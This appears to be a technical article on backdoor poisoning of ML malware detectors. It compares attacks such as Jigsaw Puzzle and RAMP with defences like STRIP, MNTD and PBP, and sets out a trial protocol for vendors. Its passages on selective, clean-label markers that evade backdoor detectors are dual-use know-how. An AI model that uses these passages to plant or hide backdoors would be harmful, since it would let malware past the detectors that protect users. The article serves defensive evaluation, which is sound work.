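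Someone checking a single purchased model also has to consider how common backdoors are. Suppose two of every 100 models on the market have a backdoor, and a threshold catches 85% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 15% of clean ones. Out of 100 models, the check would flag about 1.7 backdoored ones and 14.7 clean ones, so only about one in ten flagged models would have a backdoor. A positive result is a reason to investigate the supplier and test further, but it is not enough to reject the model.

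### Mixing incoming files with clean ones

STRIP checks each input while the classifier is in use. It mixes the input with many clean ones and classifies all the mixtures. The verdicts should vary for an ordinary input, because it loses its influence in some mixtures, but stay the same for an input with a marker that overrides everything else.

STRIP measures this with entropy. For a mixture with malware score p, the entropy in bits is

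H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A score of 0.5 gives an entropy of 1, and a score of 0.02 gives 0.14. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and flags the input if the average is unusually low.

This reasoning is weaker for malware. An image classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object should give varied answers when a photograph of a cat is blended with pictures of trucks and ships. But a malware detector may well label a benign program mixed with other benign programs as benign every time, even without a marker. Yang and colleagues also point out that adding two sparse feature vectors (lists that are mostly zeros) can produce a combination unlike any real program. The classifier may then be unsure even when the marker is present.

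STRIP was tested on an Android malware detector with an ordinary backdoor that hid 99.98% of marked malware. The test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 marked samples, each mixed with 100 clean ones. STRIP missed 33.5% of the marked samples when its threshold was set to flag 15% of clean samples, and 97% when it was set to flag 3%.

Neither setting would suit an antivirus product, because even the stricter one would flag about 300 clean files on a computer with 10,000 programs. A vendor could still run STRIP on its own servers to check files already under suspicion, where false alarms do less harm. Analysts could also use a marked file found this way to start tracing the poisoned training files.

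### A marker that protects one malware family

The 2021 attack hides any malware that carries the marker. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that Yang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, uses a marker meant to work only on the attacker's own malware family. They argue that a malware author has little reason to protect anyone else's programs, and that a narrower backdoor should be harder to detect.

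Programs by the same author tend to share code and therefore features. The attacker looks for a marker that complements those shared features, so that the network classifies a program as benign only when the program contains both. The attack is also clean-label.

For example, suppose the network gives each of two malware files a total score of 4 before converting it to a probability. If the file is from another family, the marker lowers its score to 3, which is still a 95% probability of malware, so the classifier catches it. If the file is from the attacker's own family, the marker and the shared features together lower its score to −1, a 27% probability of malware, so the classifier lets it through.

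Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from AndroZoo, a public collection. About 10% were malicious, from 400 families. The target was a neural network that used 10,000 features and was trained on two-thirds of the apps. They poisoned 0.1% of the training apps, or about 100. They ran the attack to help each of ten malware families in turn evade detection, and counted only malware that a network trained without poisoned data had detected.

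The network missed 74% to 98% of the marked malware from the protected family and 9% to 66% of the marked malware from other families, so the marker was selective for some families and only partly selective for others. The network's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, compared with 92.6% for a clean network.

The next table compares an ordinary backdoor with Jigsaw Puzzle for three malware families. The detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, and those for MNTD use query tuning.

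| Backdoor | Attack success, own family | Attack success, other malware | MNTD | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.98% of all malware | – | 0.960 | 0.801 |
| For the Mobisec family | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.518 | 0.486 |
| For the Leadbolt family | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.545 | 0.396 |
| For the Tencentprotect family | 95.4% | 50.0% | 0.533 | 0.472 |

MNTD's detection fell from near-perfect to little better than guessing when the backdoor was selective. Its meta-classifier is trained on shadow models whose backdoors work on any malware, so it learns to detect a broad reaction to a marker. A network with a selective backdoor reacts strongly only to the few queries that also resemble the protected family. Neural Cleanse did no better, because making malware look benign took changes to 20 to 28 features on the backdoored networks and 21 on the clean ones.

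The comparison overstates how much of the drop comes from selectivity. For the ordinary backdoor, Yang and colleagues drew MNTD's random markers from the features most typical of benign apps, the same source as the real marker. For Jigsaw Puzzle, they drew them from all 10,000 features. The selective backdoors also used a poison rate of only 0.1% to 0.2%.

The results for less selective families also suggest that something besides selectivity helps these backdoors evade MNTD. The marker for the Cussul family evaded MNTD even though it also hid 66% of marked malware from other families. Testing an ordinary backdoor with the same low poison rate and choice of features would show how much selectivity contributes to evasion.

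More information about the features did not help MNTD much. In another test, Yang and colleagues restricted the marker to changes that real apps could carry, including any side effects on other features. The attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time on the three families. They then gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features the attacker could use, but its score stayed between 0.476 and 0.515.

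A defender could check one malware family at a time, but Yang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by splitting their malware into smaller groups, each with its own marker. They suggest that vendors instead remove features that identify particular families and keep those common to most malware. They expect this to make a selective marker harder to build, but did not test it. The Cussul and Tencentprotect families share many features with other malware, which probably explains why their markers were less selective.

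### Why more training on clean files may not help

A vendor that has found the poisoned files can retrain without them. Repair is for defenders who lack the training data or can't identify the poisoned files in it.

Fine-tuning, the obvious repair, continues training the network on a small set of clean files, but it may leave the backdoor unchanged. In the logistic regression example, only files with the marker affect the marker's weight, so the weight never changes if none of the clean files contain the marker.

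Fine-tuning on clean data can even strengthen a backdoor whose marker is made of familiar values. Some clean benign files already match the marker, and each of them pushes the marker's weight slightly further towards benign. The tests in *PBP* fit this explanation. The researchers used the 2021 attack with familiar values on a neural network trained on EMBER, then fine-tuned the network on clean data equal to 10% of the training set. Attack success rose slightly at all four poison rates, for example from 98.79% to 99.54% at a poison rate of 1%. *PBP* suggests that benign files that overlap with the marker can reinforce the backdoor.

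In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean files through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest. The method assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary files. That is plausible for a marker with very rare values but less so for one with common values, because ordinary benign files activate the same neurons.

### Making the network forget

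Selective amnesia tries to erase everything the network has learned and then restore only the useful part. The defender first trains the network on clean files with deliberately wrong labels until it no longer classifies well. This should remove both its ability to do the ordinary task and the backdoor. Training it on clean files with correct labels then restores the ordinary task, without any examples from which it could relearn the marker.

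*Selective Amnesia* (2022) reports strong results on three image datasets, using clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the forgetting step and 10% for the recovery step. On models from TrojAI, a competition for detecting backdoors, 0.1% was enough for recovery.

Severi and colleagues had to adapt the method for security data because it was designed for models with many classes. In a ten-class image classifier, each image has nine possible wrong labels, but in a two-class model the only wrong label for malware is "benign". They tested their version on a neural network that detects Neris botnet traffic, using the same CTU-13 data as their cluster-scoring experiments.

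| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% | Not enough to prevent the attack |
| 5% | Attack success fell from about 65% to 30% |
| 10% | Attack success fell further, but the attack still worked some of the time |

Experts would have to verify 500,000 files to supply clean data equal to 5% of a malware training set of 10 million. Even with that share of clean data, nearly a third of the marked traffic got through in the test by Severi and colleagues. They tested fine-tuning only on a neural network, since it isn't well defined for random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

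### Isolating the files that a network learns too easily

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) requires the training set but not a list of the poisoned files. It assumes that a network learns the marker faster than anything else, so the poisoned files soon have the lowest losses. Early in training, ABL widens the gap between poisoned and clean files by pushing very low losses back up. It then isolates a small share of files with the lowest losses, continues training, and makes the network unlearn the isolated files by raising its loss on them.

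ABL's assumption that a network learns poisoned files first suits attacks with false labels, where only the marker explains the label. In a clean-label attack on a malware detector, the network learns typical benign files first. A poisoned file made from a suspicious-looking program may start with a high loss and keep it for a while. ABL could then isolate ordinary software and train the network to misclassify it.

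### PBP: finding the neurons behind the backdoor

PBP is a repair method for malware classifiers. The PBP paper compares how a backdoored network and a clean one respond to malware with and without a marker. The marker hardly changed the activity of the examined neurons in the clean network, but in the backdoored one it shifted the activity of some neurons, and the shift grew from layer to layer until the verdict changed.

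Without the marker, a defender can't observe this shift directly. PBP instead uses statistics saved in the network during training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers and store a running mean and variance for them. If the training data included poisoned files, those files also influenced the stored values.

The first phase produces a neuron mask, a list of the neurons most likely to support the backdoor:

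1. Start a new network with random weights and the same design.
2. Train it on the clean files to classify them correctly and to match the means and variances stored in the suspect network.
3. In each layer, select the neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those that the training tries hardest to change. By default, PBP selects the top 5%.
4. Discard the new network and keep the list.

The loss in step 2 is

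L = (classification loss) + α × (sum of the gaps in mean and variance over all layers)

Suppose a layer with one neuron has a stored mean of 1.4 and a stored variance of 0.9, and the new network's values are 1.0 and 0.6. The differences are 0.4 and 0.3, so the layer adds 0.7 to the sum. To close this gap, the new network has to reproduce signals that came partly from poisoned files. The researchers assume that the neurons that change most are the ones the backdoor depends on.

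The second phase repairs the suspect network. It adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes the network on the clean files. On alternate rounds, it reverses the gradients of the masked neurons:

new weight = old weight − η × m × g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is −1 for a masked neuron in a reversed round and 1 otherwise. With a weight of 0.80, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a normal step gives 0.75. If the gradient stays the same, a reversed step then returns the weight to 0.80.

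The example suggests one reason the repair could work. Fine-tuning on clean data tends to return a network to its backdoored state, even after the noise is added. The reversed steps counteract much of this effect in the masked neurons, while the other neurons learn to classify files with less reliance on the masked ones. Reversing the gradients in every round would damage ordinary performance, so PBP alternates between reversed and normal rounds.

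Adding more noise makes the attack succeed less often, but it also lowers accuracy on files without the marker. A mask covering only 0.1% of the neurons did not remove the backdoor, while one covering 15% damaged the network's ordinary performance.

### What PBP achieved on EMBER and AndroZoo

The researchers tested PBP against the 2021 attack on EMBER and against Jigsaw Puzzle on AndroZoo. In the Jigsaw Puzzle test, the protected family was Kuguo, the largest available target, with 2,845 samples. The table shows the results with clean data equal to 10% of the training set for EMBER and 1% for AndroZoo (983 apps).

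| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo, 1% clean data | 0.5% | 82.91% → 2.90% | 98.53% → 91.29% |
| AndroZoo, 1% clean data | 1% | 86.57% → 0.73% | 98.61% → 92.85% |
| AndroZoo, 1% clean data | 2% | 99.00% → 4.00% | 98.59% → 94.03% |
| AndroZoo, 1% clean data | 5% | 99.00% → 0.79% | 98.69% → 95.74% |
| EMBER, 10% clean data | 0.5% | 99.23% → 17.83% | 99.01% → 96.57% |
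| EMBER, 10% clean data | 1% | 98.79% → 15.44% | 98.94% → 96.52% |
| EMBER, 10% clean data | 2% | 99.43% → 17.83% | 98.98% → 96.57% |
| EMBER, 10% clean data | 5% | 99.43% → 17.58% | 98.99% → 96.41% |

On AndroZoo, the fine-tuning method in *PBP* reduced attack success from 100% to almost 0 using clean data equal to 1% of the training set, which is the result reported in the paper's abstract. On EMBER, about one in six marked files still got through, even with clean data equal to 10% of the training set. The five other fine-tuning methods in the comparison did far worse on EMBER, all leaving attack success above 99%.

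The repaired network loses too much accuracy for any vendor to ship it without further work. About 90% of the AndroZoo apps are benign, so a model that labeled every app benign would be about 90% accurate, not far below the 91.29% in the first row. According to the researchers, the lost accuracy comes from benign apps that the repaired network labels as malware. If that accounts for the whole drop, the network raises false alarms on an additional 3% to 8% of benign apps. The same calculation for EMBER gives about 5% of benign files.

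Further training recovers some of the accuracy lost in the repair. On AndroZoo with 10% clean data, the researchers trained the repaired networks for another 20 passes over the clean files with ordinary gradients. At a 0.5% poison rate, accuracy rose from 96.76% to 98.18%, close to the original 98.53%, while attack success rose from 3.83% to 5.73%. At the other three poison rates, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point and attack success fell. They didn't report this step for EMBER.

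On EMBER, even a clean network missed 70.19% of marked malware, so poisoning added only about 29 points. The repaired networks missed only 15% to 18%. PBP therefore undid the poisoning and also made the classifier stricter, which would explain the false alarms. Nested training also improved detection when there was no poison to remove, so its benefit may not come only from removing poison either.

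The AndroZoo results are cleaner evidence, because the marker got only 0.01% of the family's malware past a clean network. Jigsaw Puzzle was harder to detect than the other backdoor but easier to remove. With a 2% poison rate and 10% clean data, two simpler fine-tuning methods cut attack success to 0.03% or less and kept accuracy at 98.55%. At a 1% poison rate, the same methods left attack success above 97%, so a defender who doesn't know the poison rate couldn't rely on them.

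### What the clean data must contain

PBP needs clean files from both classes, and their variety matters more than their number. On AndroZoo, attack success was still 100% after PBP when the malware in the clean set came from only three families. It fell to 0.62% when the clean set covered about 30 of the 323 families in the training set, even though some of those families contributed only one sample.

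The ratio of malicious to benign files in the clean set also matters. On AndroZoo, attack success fell only to 49% when the clean set had one malicious app for every 100 benign ones, but fell to 0.14% when it had one for every 25. On EMBER, where the training set was balanced, a clean set with one malicious file for every ten benign ones reduced accuracy to 83%. A defender should therefore try to match the training set's proportions, and may need the supplier to disclose them.

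Repairing the classifier with more clean data did not reliably remove more of the backdoor. At a 1% poison rate on AndroZoo, the attack success rate after repair was 0.73% with 1% clean data and 13.26% with 10%, though accuracy was higher with the larger set. These figures come from different backdoored networks, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers assume that the clean set contains no poisoned files and leave the effect of such files for future work. A defender who draws the set from the same feed that supplied the original training data could reintroduce the marker. Public malware collections can supply the malicious half. The benign half is riskier because it is where a clean-label attacker's files would be. A company with a few thousand programs from verified publishers has a reasonable starting point, if no attacker compromised those publishers.

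PBP also requires a neural network with batch normalisation layers, so it can't repair LightGBM.

### Tests on raw-byte detectors

The most recent defence tests come from *RAMP*, a September 2026 preprint about attacks on these detectors. Earlier attackers chose benign programs that already resembled malware. In RAMP, the attacker alters benign programs until the detector scores them as probable malware, then adds the marker. The attacker doesn't need to know the model or its features but must be able to query the detector for scores.

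The altered programs mostly kept their benign labels. The researchers submitted 100 programs from each of two variants of the attack to VirusTotal, where an average of about 0.5 engines flagged each file. Only 1% of the files had at least the five detections that EMBER2024 requires to label a file malicious, though its stricter rule for benign files would have excluded some of the others.

The targets were MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later version with an extra component that filters its internal signals. The researchers took networks already trained on EMBER and fine-tuned them on 32,000 files. In the tests at a 1% poisoning rate, 320 of those files were poisoned. The paper claims attack success of over 90% on MalConv at that rate, but the two variants of the attack averaged 73% and 65% over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations of about 19 and 21 points. On MalConvGCG,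 both averaged about 14%.

The averages still show a strong attack, since the same marker in unaltered benign programs reached only 5.5% on MalConv. But for a vendor, 65% to 73% is a better estimate of a typical attempt, and 90% is what a lucky attacker might get. Adding more poisoned files made little difference, with averages of 73% and 77% on MalConv at a 10% poison rate.

The researchers tested the defences on one backdoored network of each type. The MalConv network's backdoor was much stronger than average, with an attack success of 95.43%.

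| Detector | Defence | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Fine-pruning | 95.43% → 88.60% | 98.86% → 98.48% |
| MalConv | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 95.43% → 99.85% | 98.86% → 55.95% |
| MalConvGCG | Fine-pruning | 21.93% → 14.92% | 99.01% → 99.02% |
| MalConvGCG | Anti-Backdoor Learning | 21.93% → 0.00% | 99.00% → 50.00% |

Fine-pruning deleted the 30% of channels (groups of neurons) that responded least to clean files, but attack success fell by only about seven percentage points on each detector. The researchers conclude that the backdoor isn't confined to a few idle channels, which is consistent with the doubts about using fine-pruning against clean-label attacks.

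ABL isolated the 320 files (1%) with the lowest losses. A random sample of that size would have included about three poisoned files. ABL caught none on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG, so nearly everything it made the networks unlearn was clean, which probably explains why accuracy collapsed. The 0% attack success on MalConvGCG doesn't show that the defense worked, because a detector that labeled every file as malware would also catch all marked malware and have 50% accuracy on the balanced test set.

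STRIP missed every marked file on both detectors when the researchers set it to flag 5% of clean files. They had adapted it by adding content from benign programs to each test file. A raw-byte detector may respond differently to that content than an image classifier does to blended pictures, so the adaptation could partly explain the failure.

The tests did not include PBP, selective amnesia or MNTD. PBP's own malware tests, on EMBER and AndroZoo, used feature vectors, so a vendor can't infer from them whether PBP would repair a raw-byte detector after an attack like RAMP.

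## Testing a defence before relying on it

Most published defences worked against some markers and failed against others, and their results often varied with the model and the dataset. A vendor therefore can't tell from a paper how well a defence will protect its own classifier. To find out, the vendor can poison a copy of its training data and run the defence on that copy.

### Running the trial

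The copy should contain feature vectors, not program files, because a vector can't run and nobody can submit it to a threat feed by mistake. The vendor should store the copy separately, block the production pipeline from reading it, and never ship a classifier trained on it. The trial doesn't require any uploads. *RAMP* sent marked programs to VirusTotal and labelled each one as synthetic in a comment, but a company that collects files automatically may never read such comments.

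The trial has seven steps:

1. Sort the vectors by the date when each file first appeared. Use the older ones for training and the newest for testing, and set aside the last few weeks of the training period for choosing thresholds and other settings.
2. Train a classifier on the clean copy as a baseline.
3. Add a published benchmark marker to a fixed number of benign training vectors, keep their labels, and train a second classifier.
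4. Apply the defence to the poisoned copy and train a third.
5. Apply the defence to the clean copy and train a fourth.
6. Test all four on the newest files, using the malware both with and without the marker.
7. Repeat the trial with other markers, poison rates and random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run).

| Training data | Defence applied | What the classifier shows |
|---|---|---|
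| Clean | No | How much malware the marker hides without any poisoning |
| Poisoned | No | Whether the attack worked in the first place |
| Poisoned | Yes | How much of the backdoor is left |
| Clean | Yes | What the defence costs when nobody is attacking |

Published studies often leave out the first or last of these. Without the first, a vendor may blame poisoning for a marker that also fools an unpoisoned detector. In their 2024 tests on network traffic, Severi and colleagues found a marker that fooled even an unpoisoned neural network, and they placed it outside the scope of their defence. To test a filter, the vendor should also delete as many benign files at random as the filter removed, retrain, and check that the filter does better than random deletion.

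The main measurements are attack success, clean accuracy and the false positive rate. The vendor should measure attack success on the same malware each time, such as the files that the baseline catches before the marker is added. A defence can lower attack success just by making the classifier more likely to flag any file. To rule this out, the vendor can set the four classifiers' thresholds to give the same false positive rate in the tuning weeks, then compare attack success again.

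### Why poison recall is not enough

A filter that removes 90% of 6,000 poisoned files still leaves 600, or about 0.1% of a training set of 600,000. The table shows the poisoned files that remain at different levels of recall, alongside the accuracy that Severi and colleagues measured in 2021 at the same poison rates. The accuracy figures are for their most effective eight-feature marker, with the attacker free to change any feature.

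| Poison recall | Poisoned files left | Share of training set | LightGBM's accuracy on marked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 1% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 1,500 | 0.25% | 30.9% |
| 90% | 600 | 0.1% | not tested |
| 99.5% | 30 | 0.005% | not tested |

The trend for one marker is a poor guide to another. Each halving of the poison roughly tripled accuracy for one marker, which suggests that 0.1% would do much less damage, but with a 16-feature marker, accuracy was still only 2.5% at a poison rate of 0.25%. Jigsaw Puzzle and the sparse-value markers of Tian and colleagues also worked at rates of 0.1% or less.

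The vendor has to retrain on exactly the files the filter left and measure attack success. Poisoning a fresh copy at 0.1% isn't an adequate substitute, because the 600 remaining poisoned files are the hardest for the filter to distinguish from ordinary software and may affect the classifier differently from 600 chosen at random. Poison recall can still help explain the result, for example by showing whether a defence failed because it missed many poisoned files or because the few it missed were enough for the attack to succeed.

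### Counting false alarms

Suppose a vendor's product checks 10 million benign files a day. If a defence raises the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, false alarms rise from 100,000 to 110,000 a day. Customers would have to deal with the extra 10,000 even if nobody ever attacked the training data.

A small test can't detect a change of this size. On 10,000 benign files, the two rates would produce about 100 and 110 false alarms, and chance alone can easily shift either count by ten. On a million files, they would produce about 10,000 and 11,000, and chance would typically shift each count by only about 100.

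Clean accuracy can hide the same problem if half the test files are malicious. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 94.48% of malware and raised false alarms on 1% of benign files. On a balanced test set, about 99% of its alarms would be correct, but with 55 benign files for every malicious one, only about 63% would be. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), a plan for testing a tool that ranks suspicious files, would test it at a range of realistic ratios, including this one. The plan is to keep all the benign test files and repeatedly draw smaller samples of the malware, and a vendor could use the same method.

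Severi and colleagues' 2024 malware tests show why a trial needs all these measurements. The team applied iterative cluster scoring to a tenth of EMBER's labelled training files, then either discarded the leftover clusters or altered their most important features. The table shows average results for LightGBM over two conspicuous markers, with two runs of each.

| Poison rate | Attack success: no defence | Discard | Alter | False positives: discard | False positives: alter |
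|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.53% | 6.19% | 25.66% | 2.03% | 1.65% |
| 1% | 34.27% | 7.04% | 25.13% | 2.08% | 1.64% |
| 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 68.18% | 2.13% | 1.64% |
| 4% | 98.67% | 6.22% | – | 2.05% | – |

Discarding clusters removed much of the backdoor, but at a 1% poison rate it caused 0.44 percentage points more false positives than altering them. That is 44,000 more false alarms for every 10 million benign files scanned a day. The tables of malware results don't include the false positive rate of the same classifier without a defence, so they don't show how much either option changes it.

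Altering the clusters sometimes made the attack more successful. In a version of the method that chose suspicious clusters by how their loss changed, the increase was larger with a marker of familiar values, where attack success rose from 9.09% to 36.04% at a 1% poison rate. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that altering performed poorly but don't explain the increase. The altered vectors, which keep their benign labels, may teach the classifier to treat more malware as benign. Running the defence on unpoisoned data would help check this.

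### Common faults in published tests

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how 183 papers from leading security and AI conferences tested their backdoor defences. They also reran 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They found the following:

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images | over 73% |
| Tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence | about 58% |
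| Reported running time | about 5% |
| Reported how well the attack was hidden | 9 of 183 |

Much of this evidence concerns image models, and all the new experiments used images, so the percentages don't measure how often malware studies have the same faults. However, several of those faults do appear in the malware studies.

RAMP's attack success varied so widely between seeds that a single run could make the same defence look excellent or useless. Abad and colleagues repeated one image experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. The 2024 malware results average only two runs per marker, which may explain why discarding clusters appeared to work better at a 4% poison rate than at 2%. A vendor should test with at least five seeds, or more if the results vary widely, and report the worst run as well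 as the average.

A test that uses only rare-value markers overstates how well the filter works, because those markers are conspicuous. Abad and colleagues found that most papers also used attacks with false labels. A trial for an anti-malware vendor should include clean-label markers with rare, familiar and compromise values, planted both in random benign files and in files that resemble malware.

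If researchers choose a filter's removal threshold by seeing which value catches the most poison in the attack they test it on, the result only shows how well the filter works for someone who already knows the best threshold. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list this among ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined 30 prominent security papers and found at least three of the pitfalls in each. They also warn against removing outliers using statistics from the training and test data together, an easy mistake to make with a filter. The vendor should choose the settings using some markers and then test them, unchanged, on others.

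A defence's settings may work on one dataset and fail on another, even if the attacker does nothing special. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) attributes many failures to this sensitivity. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, a defence called Metasift kept about 71% accuracy on ImageNet and nearly eliminated the backdoor. On the smaller CIFAR-100, it left the model with about 13% accuracy even when the data wasn't poisoned, while some other defences kept about 80%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made several perform worse than they could have.

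If a study divides files into training and test sets at random, the classifier can train on software newer than some of the test files. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered split is relevant to a product in use. The RAMP experiments used a random split, so their results don't show how the attack or the defences would perform on later software. The benign and malicious files should also come from the same period. Otherwise, as *TESSERACT* (2024) explains, a classifier may learn to recognise the period instead of the malware.

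Results from a single cut-off date can also be misleading. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) found that results for Android malware classifiers changed with the choice of dates, and recommends averaging over several. A vendor could run the trial with three or four cut-off dates, repeating the poisoning, defence and retraining each time.

A marker tested only on feature vectors, as in the study by Utomo and colleagues, may be one that no real file could carry. Such a marker can make an attack look too strong, or a filter look too good, since an impossible combination of values is easy to spot. A trial on vectors should therefore include markers limited to features that researchers have changed in working programs, such as the 17 from 2021. The vendor can report results for unrestricted markers separately as a worst case.

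### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A real attacker may learn how the defence works and choose the marker accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on evasion attacks, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. If the vendor then changes the defence, the attacker gets to adapt again before the final test.

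Standard attacks may fail against a new defence simply because they were designed for older ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore describes tests with standard attacks as necessary but of very limited value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work a proper test takes. It covers thirteen published defences, and testing them involved looking for possible weaknesses in each paper and its code, then designing attacks to suit each defence.

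Research on poisoning has been less strict about this, according to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). That paper tests its own defence against an attacker who trains a substitute model with the same defence and settings, then uses that model to prepare the poison. Severi and colleagues' 2024 paper discusses adaptive attacks on cluster scoring but doesn't test any.

A vendor running its own trial can have people who didn't build the defence play the attacker. These testers should get a full description of the defence, including its settings, and be able to run it on the research copy as often as they like. The vendor should set limits in advance, such as the highest poison rate and the features the testers may change, based on what a real attacker could manage. Otherwise, the vendor may reject a useful defence because of an attack that nobody could carry out.

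The worst result matters most. Suppose a defence leaves attack success at 1%, 2%, 3% and 61% against four markers. The average is about 17%, but an attacker who knows the defence will use the fourth marker. If the testers find no such marker, the vendor has learned only that they couldn't break the defence within the limits of the test. A certified defence does give a guarantee, but only up to the number of poisoned files it covers.

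### Accepting, rejecting or combining defences

The vendor should write down its criteria before the trial, so that a disappointing result doesn't lead to a looser standard. For example, it could accept a defence that meets all of these conditions:

- Attack success is at most two percentage points above the clean baseline's for every marker, seed and cut-off date, including the adaptive attacks.
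- The false positive rate rises by at most 0.05 points, which means 5,000 more false alarms a day on 10 million benign files.
- Detection of new malware families doesn't fall noticeably.
- The defence finishes in the time available between retrainings.

The figures are examples, and a vendor whose customers tolerate fewer false alarms would choose a lower limit. The vendor should reject a defence that does no better than random deletion, needs information the vendor won't have (such as the true poison rate), or makes any realistic attack more successful. Based on the published malware results, altering the leftover clusters would fail on the last of these criteria.

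A defence that fails some conditions may still be useful alongside other defences. For example, a vendor that can accept the false alarms could keep Isolation Forest to rule out conspicuous markers and use another method against the rest. Limiting how many files each source can contribute also works well with a filter, since fewer poisoned files then reach it.

The vendor can't predict how well defences will work together from separate tests. Suppose two filters each remove 70% of 6,000 poisoned files. Together they leave about 540 if they miss files independently, but 1,800 if they miss the same ones. If each filter also deletes 4% of the clean benign files, together they could delete between 4% and 8%. The vendor should therefore test the combination as a single defence, retraining the detector with all the filters in place and running an adaptive attack against the whole combination.
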